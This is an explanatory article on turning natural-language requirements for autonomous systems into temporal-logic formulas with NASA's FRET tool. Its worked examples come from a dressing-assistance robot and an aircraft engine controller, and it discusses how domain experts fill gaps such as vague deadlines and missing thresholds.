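# Formalising natural-language requirements for autonomous systems: the role of domain experts and the use of formal specifications in design

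## Requirements, specifications and opaque components

Before engineers build a robot, they write down what it must do and what it must never do. These statements are called requirements, and most are written in English or another natural language. Formalising a requirement means restating it in a mathematical language so that a program can check a design against it. Aircraft and railway engineers have long done this. It is harder for autonomous systems because nobody can list in advance the situations they will meet.

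People tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system decides how, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap by a working group of the engineering society IEEE. The roadmap adds three characteristics: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of goals, humans intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. It does not list intelligence as one of them. An assembly-line robot may run all day without help and still count as automated rather than autonomous, because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict every decision it makes. Engineers cannot do this for a robot that helps someone into a jacket, because the person may fidget, lose their balance or change their mind.

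### A robot that helps people dress

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) analyses the hazards of a dressing robot that the I-DRESS research project developed for people with disabilities and for health workers who have to put on surgical gowns. The robot is a Baxter, which has two arms that move somewhat like human ones. It has microphones and cameras, and it measures the current in its motors, which rises when an arm meets resistance. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a dressing robot with force sensors and a chatbot, through which the user can report pain or help to free a caught garment.

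*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) expresses as formulas the requirements for a robot that helps people dress. A session starts when the user agrees aloud to take part. The robot then finds the garment, grasps it, holds it in position and draws it over the user's arms, and the user confirms aloud that the job is done. The paper divides this task into garment identification, preparation, approach to the user, arm insertion and completion. Other dressing robots divide the task differently. The two-armed system in *Wearing A Coat* (2026) has three phases: the first sleeve, an adjustment of garment and body, then both sleeves together. All three would fall more or less within "arm insertion" in the first scheme, so the name of a stage needs a definition before a requirement can rely on it.

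Delgado Bellamy and colleagues list 41 hazards that start with an error by the user and 105 that start with an error by the robot. Three of them will do for most purposes here:

- The garment snags, and the robot keeps pulling.
- The user loses balance or gets tangled in the cloth, and the robot drags or strikes them.
- The user moves into the robot's path or blocks its view, and the robot loses track of where they are.

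Delgado Bellamy and colleagues point out that an emergency stop, which safety standards often recommend for the last of these, can hurt a person whom the robot is dressing.

### From requirement to design

A requirement for the lost-user hazard might read: "If the robot loses track of the user, it shall stop moving."

A formal specification consists of requirements written in a language in which each sentence has one mathematically defined meaning. One such requirement, put into words, might be "At every step, if *tracking lost* is true, then *stopped* is true at that same step."

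A design describes how the machine will do this: "A supervisor program reads the tracker's status on every control cycle and halts both arms when the status is 'lost'."

The literature uses "specification" more loosely. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, use it for any description of what a system should do and reserve "formal" for mathematical descriptions. The most important distinction is between the behaviour people want and how the machine works. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, writes φ for a formula that states the wanted behaviour and *M* for a mathematical model of the system. A proof then has to establish whether *M* satisfies φ (*M* ⊨ φ). Some tools instead extract φ from the program code. This compares the code with a description of itself, so a match is poor evidence that the code does what anyone wanted.

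Verification checks that a design or program meets its specification, for example that in every possible run of the supervisor, the arms are still whenever tracking is lost. Validation checks that the specification captures what people want, for example by asking a physiotherapist whether the arms should freeze even when the user's elbow is halfway down a sleeve. The physiotherapist may well disagree, given the warning about emergency stops. In that case, the supervisor could pass verification and still injure someone.

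### The usual parts, and the ones nobody can read

Most autonomous systems have much the same parts. In the dressing robot, perception turns camera images and sound into facts such as the position of the user's elbow. Decision-making chooses whether to carry on, ask for help or give up. Planning works out a path for the sleeve, control turns that path into motor commands while monitoring the force, and actuation is the motors and grippers. The boundaries between these parts vary from machine to machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of an underwater pipe-inspection vehicle, which also has parts that estimate the surrounding environment and build a model of the world.

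An opaque component is a part whose behaviour engineers cannot practically understand or prove from its internals. A neural network is opaque even though anyone with a copy can print out every number in it. The network computes an elbow position from pixels through a very large number of multiplications and additions, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, chose the numbers. None of those numbers need stand for "elbow" or "sleeve", so a person can read them all and still not know what the network will output for an untried picture. Farrell and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learned components' lack of explicit, interpretable meaning and their high sensitivity to the data behind them.

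Even if the network were readable, proving a perception component correct would require someone to first write down what "correct" means, and no formula picks out exactly the images that contain a human elbow. In the workshop report's driving example, a perception system detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus, and the car infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

Not every learned component is opaque. An engineer can follow a small decision tree branch by branch even when an algorithm learned it from data. Conventional programs can also be opaque, for example to a buyer who never gets the source code. Some tools can prove particular properties of neural networks, but they scale poorly, and Farrell and colleagues consider it an open problem to get from a result about one network to a guarantee about the whole system.

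### What goes wrong in ordinary sentences

A sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. Chakraborty and colleagues report a recommendation for the dressing robot that lists three measures: track where the user is, warn them when they reach a set boundary, "and/or" offer an emergency stop. This wording allows a builder to leave out the emergency stop, but it also allows a safety assessor to treat all three measures as required and reject the resulting robot.

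A vague requirement has only one reading but no precise boundary. Another requirement, for example, obliges the robot to take corrective action "in a timely manner". Readers understand the phrase but cannot tell from it whether a ten-second delay is a pass or a fail. Road law has many such phrases. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, quote a UK Highway Code rule that drivers should return to the left "as soon as you can" after overtaking, but without cutting in. Sogokon and colleagues recount that researchers who formalised German overtaking rules had to decide for themselves when a following driver counts as "endangered".

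Incompleteness is the hardest of the three to notice, because an incomplete requirement may still read clearly. For example, "If the robot loses track of the user, it shall stop moving" leaves out what happens when the cameras find the user again. The arms might be allowed to restart on their own, or they might have to wait for the user's command. Two teams could build machines that behave in opposite ways and both comply. A gap is anything that a formula must state but the sentence leaves open, and someone who knows the task has to fill it.

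### Traces and temporal logic

An atomic proposition is a basic statement about a single moment that is either true or false, such as *tracking lost*. A state records which of these statements are true at that moment, and a trace is the sequence of states a system passes through, one per step. Engineers choose how long a step lasts.

Temporal logic expresses statements about the order and timing of events. Its most common form here is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". LTL is defined over traces that never end, so the fourth state in the table below repeats for ever. Every formula in the table is true at step 1 of its trace. A dash marks a step where none of the formula's facts holds.

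| Operator | True now if | Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always *p* (G) | *p* holds now and at every later step | always *force safe* | force safe | force safe | force safe | force safe |
| eventually *p* (F) | *p* holds now or at some later step | eventually *jacket on* | – | – | – | jacket on |
| next *p* (X) | *p* holds at the following step | next *stopped* | – | stopped | – | – |
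| *p* until *q* (U) | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that | *gripping* until *sleeve on* | gripping | gripping | sleeve on | sleeve on |
| *p* release *q* (R) | *q* holds up to and including the first step where *p* holds, or for ever if *p* never does | *dressed correctly* release not *task complete* | – | – | dressed correctly | dressed correctly, task complete |

Until and release are easy to mix up. "Gripping until sleeve on" requires the sleeve to go on eventually, so the formula is false if the robot grips forever and the sleeve never goes on. Release has no such requirement, so if the jacket never sits properly, the last formula stays true as long as the robot never reports the task complete.

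The release example comes from one of the requirements that Chakraborty and colleagues formalised, which says that the dressing task counts as completed only when the robot has performed it correctly. The formula is slightly stricter than the English. Because of the words "and including", a robot violates the formula if it reports completion at step 3, when the dressing first becomes correct. It must wait at least one more step. The original sentence does not mention this delay, though it may be harmless.

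Operators can be combined, so the lost-user requirement becomes "always (if *tracking lost* then *stopped*)". A trace where tracking is lost at steps 2 and 3 but the arms are stopped only at step 2 violates it. According to Sogokon and colleagues, the response pattern "always (if *P* then eventually *Q*)" is very common. If *P* is "the user reports pain" and *Q* is "stopped", a robot that stops an hour after the report satisfies the requirement, because "eventually" has no deadline. Timed versions of the logic add one, as in "eventually, within *T* seconds", but the value of *T* has to come from outside the logic.

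In computer science, a safety property means that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. A specification normally needs both, because a robot could meet the safety requirement never to pull too hard on a sleeve by not moving at all.

LTL formulas are evaluated one trace at a time, so they cannot express "it is always possible for the user to withdraw the arm", which is a claim about futures that might never happen. For such claims, engineers use a branching logic such as computation tree logic, whose operators range over all the possible continuations from a given state.

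### Whether specification is the bottleneck

A model checker is a program that can search the possible traces of a system model for one that breaks a given formula. Preparing the formula and the model is the slow part. Rozier, who works on formal methods for aerospace at Iowa State University, called specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying and validating autonomous systems. In one project on automated air traffic control, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the model checker then ran for less than 10. In a follow-up that compared many candidate designs, preparing the inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, while the 1,620 checks averaged about five minutes each, or about 135 hours of computing in total.

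These figures support a weaker claim than the headline because they combine the work on the formulas with the work on the system model, and they come from two related studies of one application. Rozier's case for singling out specification rests on an argument about what automation can take over. A technique called synthesis derives a model from a formula and may one day remove much of the modelling effort, but it still needs the formula. At NASA, she also saw critical systems that never got a formal set of requirements and projects that wrote theirs only at the testing stage. Other requirements mixed the system's structure, its behaviour and legal justification, sometimes in a single sentence.

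Ten years on, Chakraborty and colleagues still describe specification as a major bottleneck, especially for autonomous systems. They cite Rozier for this and do not compare hours themselves. Leahy and colleagues treat precise, consistent and complete requirements as a precondition of verification. They think the hard part is defining the "reasonable" conduct that people expect of one another but leave unstated.

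The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, dated June 2026 but recording discussions from June 2024, identifies major obstacles besides specification. Its contributors agree that nearly every verification method needs a specification, and they want a common framework for writing them. But they put the modelling of unpredictable environments at the centre of verification, and they name assurance and certification as perhaps the most prominent problem across the whole field. This makes it less certain than it seemed in 2016 that specification is the single biggest obstacle. Learned perception has meanwhile made part of the specification problem worse. Given enough hours, experts could say what they wanted from an air traffic protocol, but the workshop's participants are still asking for a language in which to say what they want from a vision system.

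## How a sentence becomes a temporal-logic formula

Few engineers write temporal logic by hand, and specialists who do still make mistakes. Structured natural language, a restricted English with fixed fields, is a compromise that engineers can read and a program can translate into a formula. Chakraborty and colleagues used FRETISH, the structured language of NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), for the dressing robot. They started with 146 English requirements and finished with 117 distinct FRETISH ones. The number changed because some sentences contained several obligations and others turned out to be equivalent.

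A requirement written in English can have several meanings, and whoever writes it as a formula must choose one. NASA slides give an example from an aircraft: "Exceeding sensor limits shall latch an autopilot pullup when the pilot is in autopilot." The slides list three interpretations, and the model of the autopilot satisfied none of them. For example, the sentence does not specify whether the pull-up continues after the pilot switches the autopilot off.

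### The seven fields

A FRETISH requirement has up to seven fields, in the order below. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) added the probability field and the "whenever" condition to an older version of the language.

| Field | Needed? | What it may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Optional | A mode of operation, and whether the requirement applies in, outside, before or after it | in *detection mode* |
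| Condition | Optional | "Upon" or "whenever", then a Boolean expression | upon *loss of user tracking* |
| Component | Yes | The name of a part or of the whole system | Robot |
| Shall | Yes | The word "shall" | shall |
| Probability | Optional | An upper or lower bound between 0 and 1 | with probability ≥ 0.9 |
| Timing | Optional | One of ten timings | within 30 seconds |
| Response | Yes | "Satisfy", then a Boolean expression | satisfy *motion stopped* |

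A Boolean expression joins yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not". A fact can be a numerical comparison, such as "horizontal distance ≤ 250". The response cannot contain timing, so all timing must go in the other fields.

The scope field also has "only" versions, which are easy to misuse. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) defines "only in dressing mode" to mean that the stated behaviour must fail in the periods outside dressing mode. If a designer writes "only in dressing mode the robot shall always satisfy *gripper closed*", the gripper may still stay closed for most of the time outside dressing mode, because the opposite of "always closed" is "open at least once". To ban a closed gripper outside dressing mode, the designer has to replace "always" with "eventually", because the opposite of "eventually closed" is "never closed".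 Neither version puts any requirement on the gripper in dressing mode.

Timing counts from a trigger, the step at which the condition requires a response. If a requirement has no condition, the trigger is the start of the scope. The last column shows how many of the 117 dressing requirements use each timing.

| Timing | When the response must hold | Dressing requirements |
|---|---|---|
| immediately | At the trigger step | 45 |
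| next | One step later | 0 |
| always | At every step from the trigger on | 15 |
| never | At no step from the trigger on | 1 |
| eventually | At some step from the trigger on | 7 |
| within *N* | At some step no more than *N* after the trigger | 10 |
| for *N* | At every step up to *N* after the trigger | 0 |
| after *N* | At step *N* + 1 and not before | 1 |
| until an event | At every step before the event | 0 |
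| before an event | At some step before the event, if the event happens | 38 |

Four of the seven "eventually" requirements, all concerning communication with the user, have no timing in the text. FRET treats a missing timing as "eventually", so a writer who forgets the field produces a requirement with no deadline.

### Building the formula for a lost user

In English, requirement S04_a reads "Upon loss of user tracking, the robot shall stop its motion." The FRETISH version is "Upon *loss of user tracking* Robot shall immediately satisfy *motion stopped*."

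FRET identifies which options the fields contain, looks up the stored formula for that combination, and inserts the names the engineer used. The combination for S04_a is no scope, an "upon" condition, no probability and "immediately". FRET had 160 such combinations before the work by Mavridou and colleagues and has had 560 since.

The developers did not write each stored formula separately either. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues (2020), in *Generation of Formal Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, introduced an algorithm that assembles them from pieces, and Mavridou and colleagues extended it. With L for *loss of user tracking* and S for *motion stopped*, it works like this:

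1. The timing supplies the core. For "immediately", this is just S. For "next", it would be X S.
2. The scope limits how far the core reaches, so that a requirement lapses when its mode ends. S04_a has no scope, so S stays as it is.
3. A probability bound would go around the core at this point. S04_a has none.
4. The condition determines when the core applies. "Upon" produces two clauses, one for a loss that begins during the run and one for a loss already present at the first step.
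5. The scope would now restrict the result to the periods when its mode is active. Again there is nothing to do.

The result, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", is:

G((¬L ∧ X L) → X S) ∧ (L → S)

In the first clause, ¬L ∧ X L is true when the robot has not lost the user now but will have lost them at the next step. The operators in this formula refer only to the present and future, so the start of a loss has to be expressed from one step earlier. X S then requires the arms to be still at that next step, when the loss begins. Both uses of X refer to the same step, so the formula allows no delay between the loss and the arms being still. G applies this requirement at every step of the run.

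The first clause applies to a loss only if there is an earlier step, so it misses a loss at step 1. The second clause, L → S, covers this case. It applies only to step 1 because it has no G in front of it.

"Immediately" means "at the same step" in this formula. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the formula does not establish that the physical robot stops without delay. An arm needs time to slow down, and the tracker needs time to detect that it has lost someone.

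### "Upon" and "whenever"

In the previous section, the lost-user requirement was "always (if *tracking lost* then *stopped*)", or G(L → S). FRET generates an equivalent formula if the engineer writes "whenever" instead of "upon". The following five steps show the difference between the two words. As before, the last state repeats for ever.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
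| Tracking lost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Motion stopped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Upon" requires a stop | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| "Whenever" requires a stop | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Losses begin at steps 2 and 5, and the robot is stationary at both, so the trace satisfies the "upon" formula. At step 3 the robot moves while tracking is still lost, which violates the "whenever" formula. The "upon" formula places no requirement on step 3 because the loss began earlier. If the cameras never found the user, the "upon" formula would require the robot to be stationary only at step 1.

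"Upon" allows the robot to pause for one control cycle and then keep pulling the sleeve towards an elbow it cannot see. "Whenever" rules that out, but it also forbids the robot to loosen its pull or back away while the user is out of view. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues' warning about emergency stops applies here, because a user who has lost their balance may be hanging from the sleeve. If a physiotherapist wants the robot to halt and then slacken the cloth, neither word is enough, and the specification needs another requirement describing the permitted movement.

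FRETISH can also express the missing condition for restarting: "Upon *loss of user tracking* Robot shall until *user confirms restart* satisfy *motion stopped*." This requires the arms to stay still from when tracking is lost until the user confirms the restart, even if the cameras detect the user sooner. None of the 117 dressing requirements uses "until".

Everyday English is little help with this choice, because FRETISH treats "if", "when" and "where" as synonyms for "upon". An engineer who enters "If the robot loses track of the user, it shall stop moving" into the tool with minimal changes will therefore get the weaker formula. The industrial partner of Mavridou and colleagues, who knew formal logic, named conditions and modes as the parts of the language that novices would not understand intuitively.

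The definition of L matters as much as the keyword. "Loss of user tracking" could mean a state that lasts as long as the cameras cannot find the user, or an event that software reports for a single step. If L is the event, "whenever" also requires a stop of only one step, so changing the keyword makes no difference.

### How the developers checked the formulas

A mistake in a stored formula would affect every requirement that uses the same combination of fields, so FRET's developers built a program to test the formulas. The program generates sample traces and works out whether a requirement should be true on each one, directly from the definitions of the fields. A model checker evaluates the stored formula on the same traces, and the program reports any differences between the two results.

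Testing cannot cover every trace, so Conrad and colleagues wrote a mathematical definition of FRETISH in PVS, a program that checks proofs. They proved that a finite trace meets the definition of a requirement exactly when it satisfies the formula that FRET generates for it. The proof covers all 160 combinations that existed at the time. To check that their definition matched FRET's own, they also compared the two on 10,000 generated test cases.

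Their theorem applies to past-time formulas, which FRET produces alongside the future-time ones and which suit programs that monitor a running system. The past-time version of S04_a is easier to read. It means that whenever tracking is lost at the first step, or is lost at a later step but was not lost one step before, the arms are still at that step. The formula worked through above is a future-time formula over an infinite trace, so the theorem does not cover it directly. However, FRET's test suite includes a module that checks the past-time and future-time formulas for each combination against each other.

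The evidence for the probabilistic formulas is weaker. Mavridou and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finishes and always produces a grammatical formula, but this doesn't guarantee that the formula has the right meaning. To check the meaning, they relied on tests with over 7,000 randomly generated Markov chains, which are models that move from state to state with a fixed probability for each move. The tests covered all 560 combinations, but not every possible model.

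These tests found that, in an early version, a requirement with the scope "in" a mode placed no constraint on the system if the mode never ended. A dressing robot stuck forever in its arm-insertion mode would have satisfied every requirement written for that mode. The error was a single word in an intermediate language, "optional" instead of "weak", and the developers say a manual review could easily have missed it.

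All this checking starts from the FRETISH sentence. A person or a language model must first translate the English into FRETISH, and the proof does not cover mistakes in that translation. One aviation requirement that Mavridou and colleagues print has "probability greater than 0.99%" in English but "probability > 0.9999" in FRETISH. Read literally, the English allows a detector that misses 99 runway incursions in 100.

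### Deadlines

In requirement R103, the FRETISH version replaces the vague "in a timely manner" with "within 30 seconds", a figure that a domain expert helped to choose. With C for *corrective action required* and A for *corrective action applied*, the formula is:

G((¬C ∧ X C) → X F[0,30] A) ∧ (C → F[0,30] A)

This is the formula for S04_a with S replaced by F[0,30] A, which means "A now or within the next 30 steps". The formula omits the unit, and FRET counts time in steps, so 30 means thirty seconds only if one step lasts one second. On a controller that runs a hundred cycles a second, thirty steps take 0.3 seconds, and the engineer has to write 3,000 to get the intended deadline.

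Because the condition is "upon", a deadline is set only when correction becomes necessary. If a second problem arises before the first has cleared, C stays true, so the second problem gets no deadline.

Under the definition that Conrad and colleagues use for finite traces, a deadline that falls after the end of the recording counts as met. If someone switches the recorder off 20 seconds after the need for correction arises, the log passes even if the robot did nothing. The same applies when a requirement is limited to a mode and that mode ends before the deadline.

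### Probabilities

Some requirements, especially those on sensors, cannot hold every time. S07_a requires the robot to detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". Its FRETISH version is "Whenever *potential collision* Robot shall with probability ≥ 0.9 immediately satisfy *collision detected*".

For such requirements, FRET generates formulas in PCTL* (probabilistic computation tree logic star). This logic adds an operator P to the ones in LTL. P≥0.9[ψ] is true in a state if, from that state, the futures that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least 0.9. To evaluate it, a tool needs a model with probabilities in it, such as a Markov chain. With K for *potential collision* and D for *collision detected*, FRET's output for S07_a is:

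P≥1[G(K → P≥0.9[D])]

The outer P≥1 means the rest of the formula holds with probability 1. Mavridou and colleagues deliberately placed the other bound inside, so that it applies separately at each potential collision. Suppose 5% of dressing sessions involve a potential collision and the robot never detects any of them. The robot would satisfy a single bound around the whole requirement, P≥0.9[G(K → D)], because there is nothing to detect in 95% of sessions, but it fails the requirement when the bound is inside.

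However, the 0.9 in S07_a has no effect. "Immediately" means that the formula checks D only in the current state, where D is already either true or false. Its probability is therefore 1 or 0, so requiring at least 0.9 amounts to requiring detection every time. Mavridou and colleagues give this reason for not placing the probability field directly before the response, but the "immediately" timing brings the problem back. An aviation requirement in their paper avoids this by specifying detection "at the next timepoint". The same change to S07_a gives P≥0.9[X D], where the 0.9 does have an effect because the next state is still uncertain.

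Even the corrected formula leaves out half of what people usually mean by accuracy. It limits missed collisions but not false alarms, so a robot that reports a collision at every step would satisfy it. A second requirement would be needed to limit false alarms.

### How many requirements fit

Mavridou and colleagues tried to express 391 requirements in the extended FRETISH and succeeded with 334, or 85%.

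| Source | Requirements | Expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of industrial requirements in transport and defence | 133 | 108 |
| Papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
| Public benchmark for verification tools | 38 | 30 |
| Aerospace company RTX, for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing | 21 | 21 |

The researchers wrote the RTX set with the company while they worked on the tool, so the tool's perfect score on it is not surprising. Without that set, the score is still 313 of 370, or 85%. The researchers also left out requirements that PCTL* cannot express, such as limits on long-run averages or accumulated cost, so the 85% is not a share of all the probabilistic requirements engineers might want to write.

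According to the paper, 49 of the 57 failures came from timing that older versions of FRET could not express either. Many needed an "until" with a deadline or a time window that starts in the future, as in "The robot shall begin to move between two and five seconds after its spoken warning." The other eight nested one probability inside another in ways the language does not allow.

Five combinations of fields account for 70% of the successes, and all 334 successes use only 43 of the 560 possible combinations. This fits an observation by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* that mission developers at NASA needed help at first but soon became effective because their requirements fell into recurring patterns. None of the five combinations has a scope, whereas a third of the RTX requirements apply only in or around a particular mode. The company's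 engineers were surprised that the published requirements so rarely do.

### Other notations

FRETISH borrows from several earlier notations, some of which engineers still use on their own. Other notations deal with physical quantities, for which FRETISH is poorly suited. The table shows one way to write a lost-user requirement in each notation, with invented numbers.

| Notation | The requirement | Left open |
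|---|---|---|
| EARS | While tracking is lost, the robot shall keep its arms still. | What "lost" and "still" mean |
| Specification patterns | *Stopped* responds to *tracking lost*, throughout the run. | The deadline |
| SpeAR | At every step, if tracking is lost now, the arms are still now. | Promises without a deadline |
| Signal temporal logic | Always, if tracking is lost, arm speed falls below 0.01 m/s within 0.2 s. | Whether the arm can do this |
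| Differential dynamic logic | If the gap is at least the braking distance, then the arm never touches the user while it brakes. | Whether the measured gap is right |

EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax) consists of five sentence templates. A plain "shall" sentence states something that always applies, "when" introduces an event, "while" a state, "where" an optional feature and "if … then" an unwanted situation. The writer has to choose between "when" and "while", much as between "upon" and "whenever". *Just Formal Enough?* (Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues, 2017) reports that Rolls-Royce and many other organisations use EARS. But the words inside each template remain ordinary English, and EARS alone does not produce a formula. The paper's own tool, EARS-CTRL, adds a glossary of controller terms so that software can analyse the sentences.

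The specification patterns that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published in 1999 are a catalogue of common formula shapes, such as "*Q* responds to *P*" or "*P* never happens", each with a choice of scopes. An engineer who finds the right entry gets a formula that an expert has already worked out, but a requirement that matches no entry still needs a specialist. The original patterns specify the order of events but not their timing, and later researchers added versions with deadlines and probabilities. *From Natural Language Requirements to the Verification of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2023) describes how developers at the physics laboratory CERN connected PLCverif, their tool for verifying industrial controller programs, to FRET so that users can write requirements in structured English.

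SpeAR is a tool with an English-like language that translates into past-time LTL. A past-time formula can express a deadline by looking back. For example, it can require that there is never a step at which pain was reported ten steps earlier and the robot has not stopped since. It cannot express "eventually" without a deadline, because at any given moment the event might still happen later. This limit seldom matters for a dressing robot, which needs deadlines anyway.

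Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary continuously, such as force and speed. Its basic facts are inequalities, and its deadlines are in real time rather than steps. It gives a score as well as a yes or no. For the requirement "always, force ≤ 20 newtons", a run with readings of 12, 17 and 19.5 has margins of 8, 3 and 0.5, and its score is the smallest margin, 0.5. A run that peaks at 21 newtons scores −1. For "eventually", the score is the largest margin instead. FRETISH accepts the same inequality but would not distinguish a run that peaks at 19.5 newtons from one that peaks at 5. A designer needs the score to know how close the robot came to hurting someone. STL describes only the signals, so it provides no way to prove from the arm's mechanics that the force will stay below the limit.

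Differential dynamic logic includes the mechanics. It deals with hybrid systems, in which a program makes separate decisions while physical quantities change continuously between them. A formula in this logic can serve as a contract, a pair of an assumption and a guarantee:

assumption → [(control; motion)*] guarantee

The program "control" makes a decision, and "motion" is a set of differential equations describing what the arm then does. The star means that the two repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the contract means that if the assumption holds at the start, the guarantee holds however the run turns out.

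For the simplest case, let an arm approach the user at speed *v*, with a gap *d* and a braking rate *b* greater than zero. While the arm brakes, the gap shrinks at rate *v* and the speed falls at rate *b* until it reaches zero. The contract is:

(*v* ≥ 0 ∧ *v*² ≤ 2*bd*) → [brake] *d* ≥ 0

The assumption requires the gap to be at least as long as the braking distance, *v*²/2*b*. At 0.2 metres per second, with braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the arm needs 4 centimetres to stop. If the controller may take up to 0.1 seconds to react to the loss, the arm travels another 2 centimetres before braking, so the gap must be at least 6 centimetres. This logic accounts for the physical delay that "immediately" leaves out of S04_a, but somebody has to write equations for the arm, and a person often has to guide the proof for anything more complicated. The contract also assumes that the user keeps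 still, because equations for a moving user are much harder to write.

### What none of them expresses well

People use words whose meanings depend on one another. In their discussions with experts, Chakraborty and colleagues found that "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe" had slightly different meanings in the dressing requirements, and that a correct value also had to be valid and accurate. FRET has no way to record such a relationship. In most logics, a specialist can add it as an extra formula, but the writer first has to notice that it is missing.

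A formula also captures only the distinctions that its propositions make. One dressing requirement is that the robot must listen for the user's voice during its own audio messages, and another is that it must stop the message when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which requires the robot to stop the audio if it detects speech. A robot with its microphone off would never detect speech, so it would satisfy both requirements as formalised.

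A similar problem affects every notation in the table. "Tracking lost" will normally be a signal that the tracker produces. If the tracker mistakes a coat stand for the user and tracks it with high confidence, the signal stays false, and the robot satisfies the lost-user requirement while it pushes a sleeve at someone it has not detected. An engineer could use any of the notations to write a stricter requirement on the distance between the estimated and actual positions of the user's elbow, but a dressing robot at work has no independent measurement of the actual position.

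## What domain experts supply that the text leaves out

Translating a requirement into FRETISH soon raises questions that its original wording does not answer. FRET makes these gaps easier to notice, because an engineer can see that a field is empty or contains only a vague phrase, but it cannot fill them. Chakraborty and colleagues found that filling them depended on domain-specific knowledge, even for a word as ordinary as "timely". A domain expert knows the task, the machine or its setting, and need not know formal logic. For the dressing robot, this could be a researcher who has run dressing trials, a physiotherapist, or someone who needs help putting on a coat every morning.

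### Seven kinds of gap

The examples below come from the dressing robot and an aircraft engine controller. In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) worked with an aerospace company to formalise the controller's requirements.

| Gap | Example | Question for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Engine: overshoot must stay within "predefined, acceptable limits" | What are the limits? |
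| Timing | Dressing: the robot takes corrective action "in a timely manner" | How many seconds is that? |
| Mode of operation | Engine: the controller shall "appropriately switch" between two modes | What should trigger a switch? |
| What a proposition refers to | Engine: "while tracking pilot commands" | Which readings count as tracking? |
| Exception | Dressing: the user asks for a garment they are already wearing | Should the robot still put it on? |
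| Starting state | Dressing: the first step of a session | What is already true at that step? |
| Assumption about people or surroundings | Dressing: the robot reminds the user not to move the garment | Will the user comply? |

Any number used as a threshold gives a valid formula, so neither the logic nor the tool can show that a number is wrong. The engine requirements use a name instead of a number. The settling time, which is how long the thrust takes to steady after a change, must be at most *settlingTimeMax*. The name makes the missing value easy to find, but someone who knows the engine still has to supply it.

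The same word can mean different deadlines in different requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced "timely" with 5 ticks in requirement R69 and with 30 seconds in R94, because the requirements apply in different situations. A tick is one step of the trace, so the domain expert has to know how long a step lasts before approving a deadline in ticks.

The engine's two modes are normal running and preventing surge or stall, in which the airflow through the compressor breaks down. The first FRETISH version of the mode requirement required the controller to change to one mode or the other, so a controller that chose normal running during a surge would have satisfied it. The company explained that the controller should compare the speed it has set for the low-pressure compressor with the speed the sensor measures. Analysing the first formula could not have produced this rule, because neither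 speed appeared in it.

FRET treats a proposition only as a name, so it would produce the same formula if the engineers had written *x17* instead of *tracking pilot commands*. The phrase occurs throughout the original engine requirements. The company defined it precisely as a situation in which the pilot's input calls for a new thrust while the engine is still producing the old one, and the thrust then has to reach the new value.

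Exceptions are harder to spot because a sentence without one looks complete. Requirement S22 requires the dressing robot to tell users when they request a garment they are already wearing. The formula covers only this message, so the robot could deliver it and then put a second jumper on over the first, which might be what the user wanted on a cold day. Temporal logic has no built-in exceptions, so the writer has to list every sensible reason for breaking a rule.

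FRET's conflict check found problems at the first step of a session in four of the six categories of dressing requirements. The check can show that the requirements leave the starting state poorly defined, but not whether the garment starts on a hook or in the gripper, or whether the user starts out sitting or standing.

Requirement S05_c obliges the robot to remind the user not to move the garment around while the robot is trying to detect it. The formula is true once the robot has given the reminder, even if the user did not hear it or has a tremor and cannot keep still. Sometimes the text does state what people must do. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four cases, including a mechanical lung ventilator whose requirements include the condition that no patient is connected during start-up and self-test. Hospital staff have to ensure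 this, and only someone who knows the ward can judge how reliably they will.

### The consultation procedure

Few people know both the robot and temporal logic. VALU3S's *Formal Requirements-Driven Verification*, guidance from a European research project, warns against using a fully formal language when engineers and formal-methods specialists meet, because the engineers have to learn its intricacies and the specialists try to settle too much detail too quickly. It recommends a structured language such as FRETISH as a compromise.

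Chakraborty and colleagues followed roughly this procedure for the dressing robot:

1. A domain expert reads all the requirements in their original wording and adds context from the hazard analysis.
2. A formaliser drafts each one in FRETISH. The formaliser also chooses the propositions at this point, and so determines which situations the formula can tell apart.
3. A second formaliser checks the drafts. In the dressing study, this applied to the safety requirements, after which the two researchers divided the remaining ones between them.
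4. Questions go back to the domain expert. They concern whether a sentence contains one obligation or several, whether two sentences require the same thing, which timing fits, and what an unclear phrase means.
5. The domain expert checks every result against the behaviour they want from the robot. A formal-methods expert checks whether the FRETISH expresses that behaviour.
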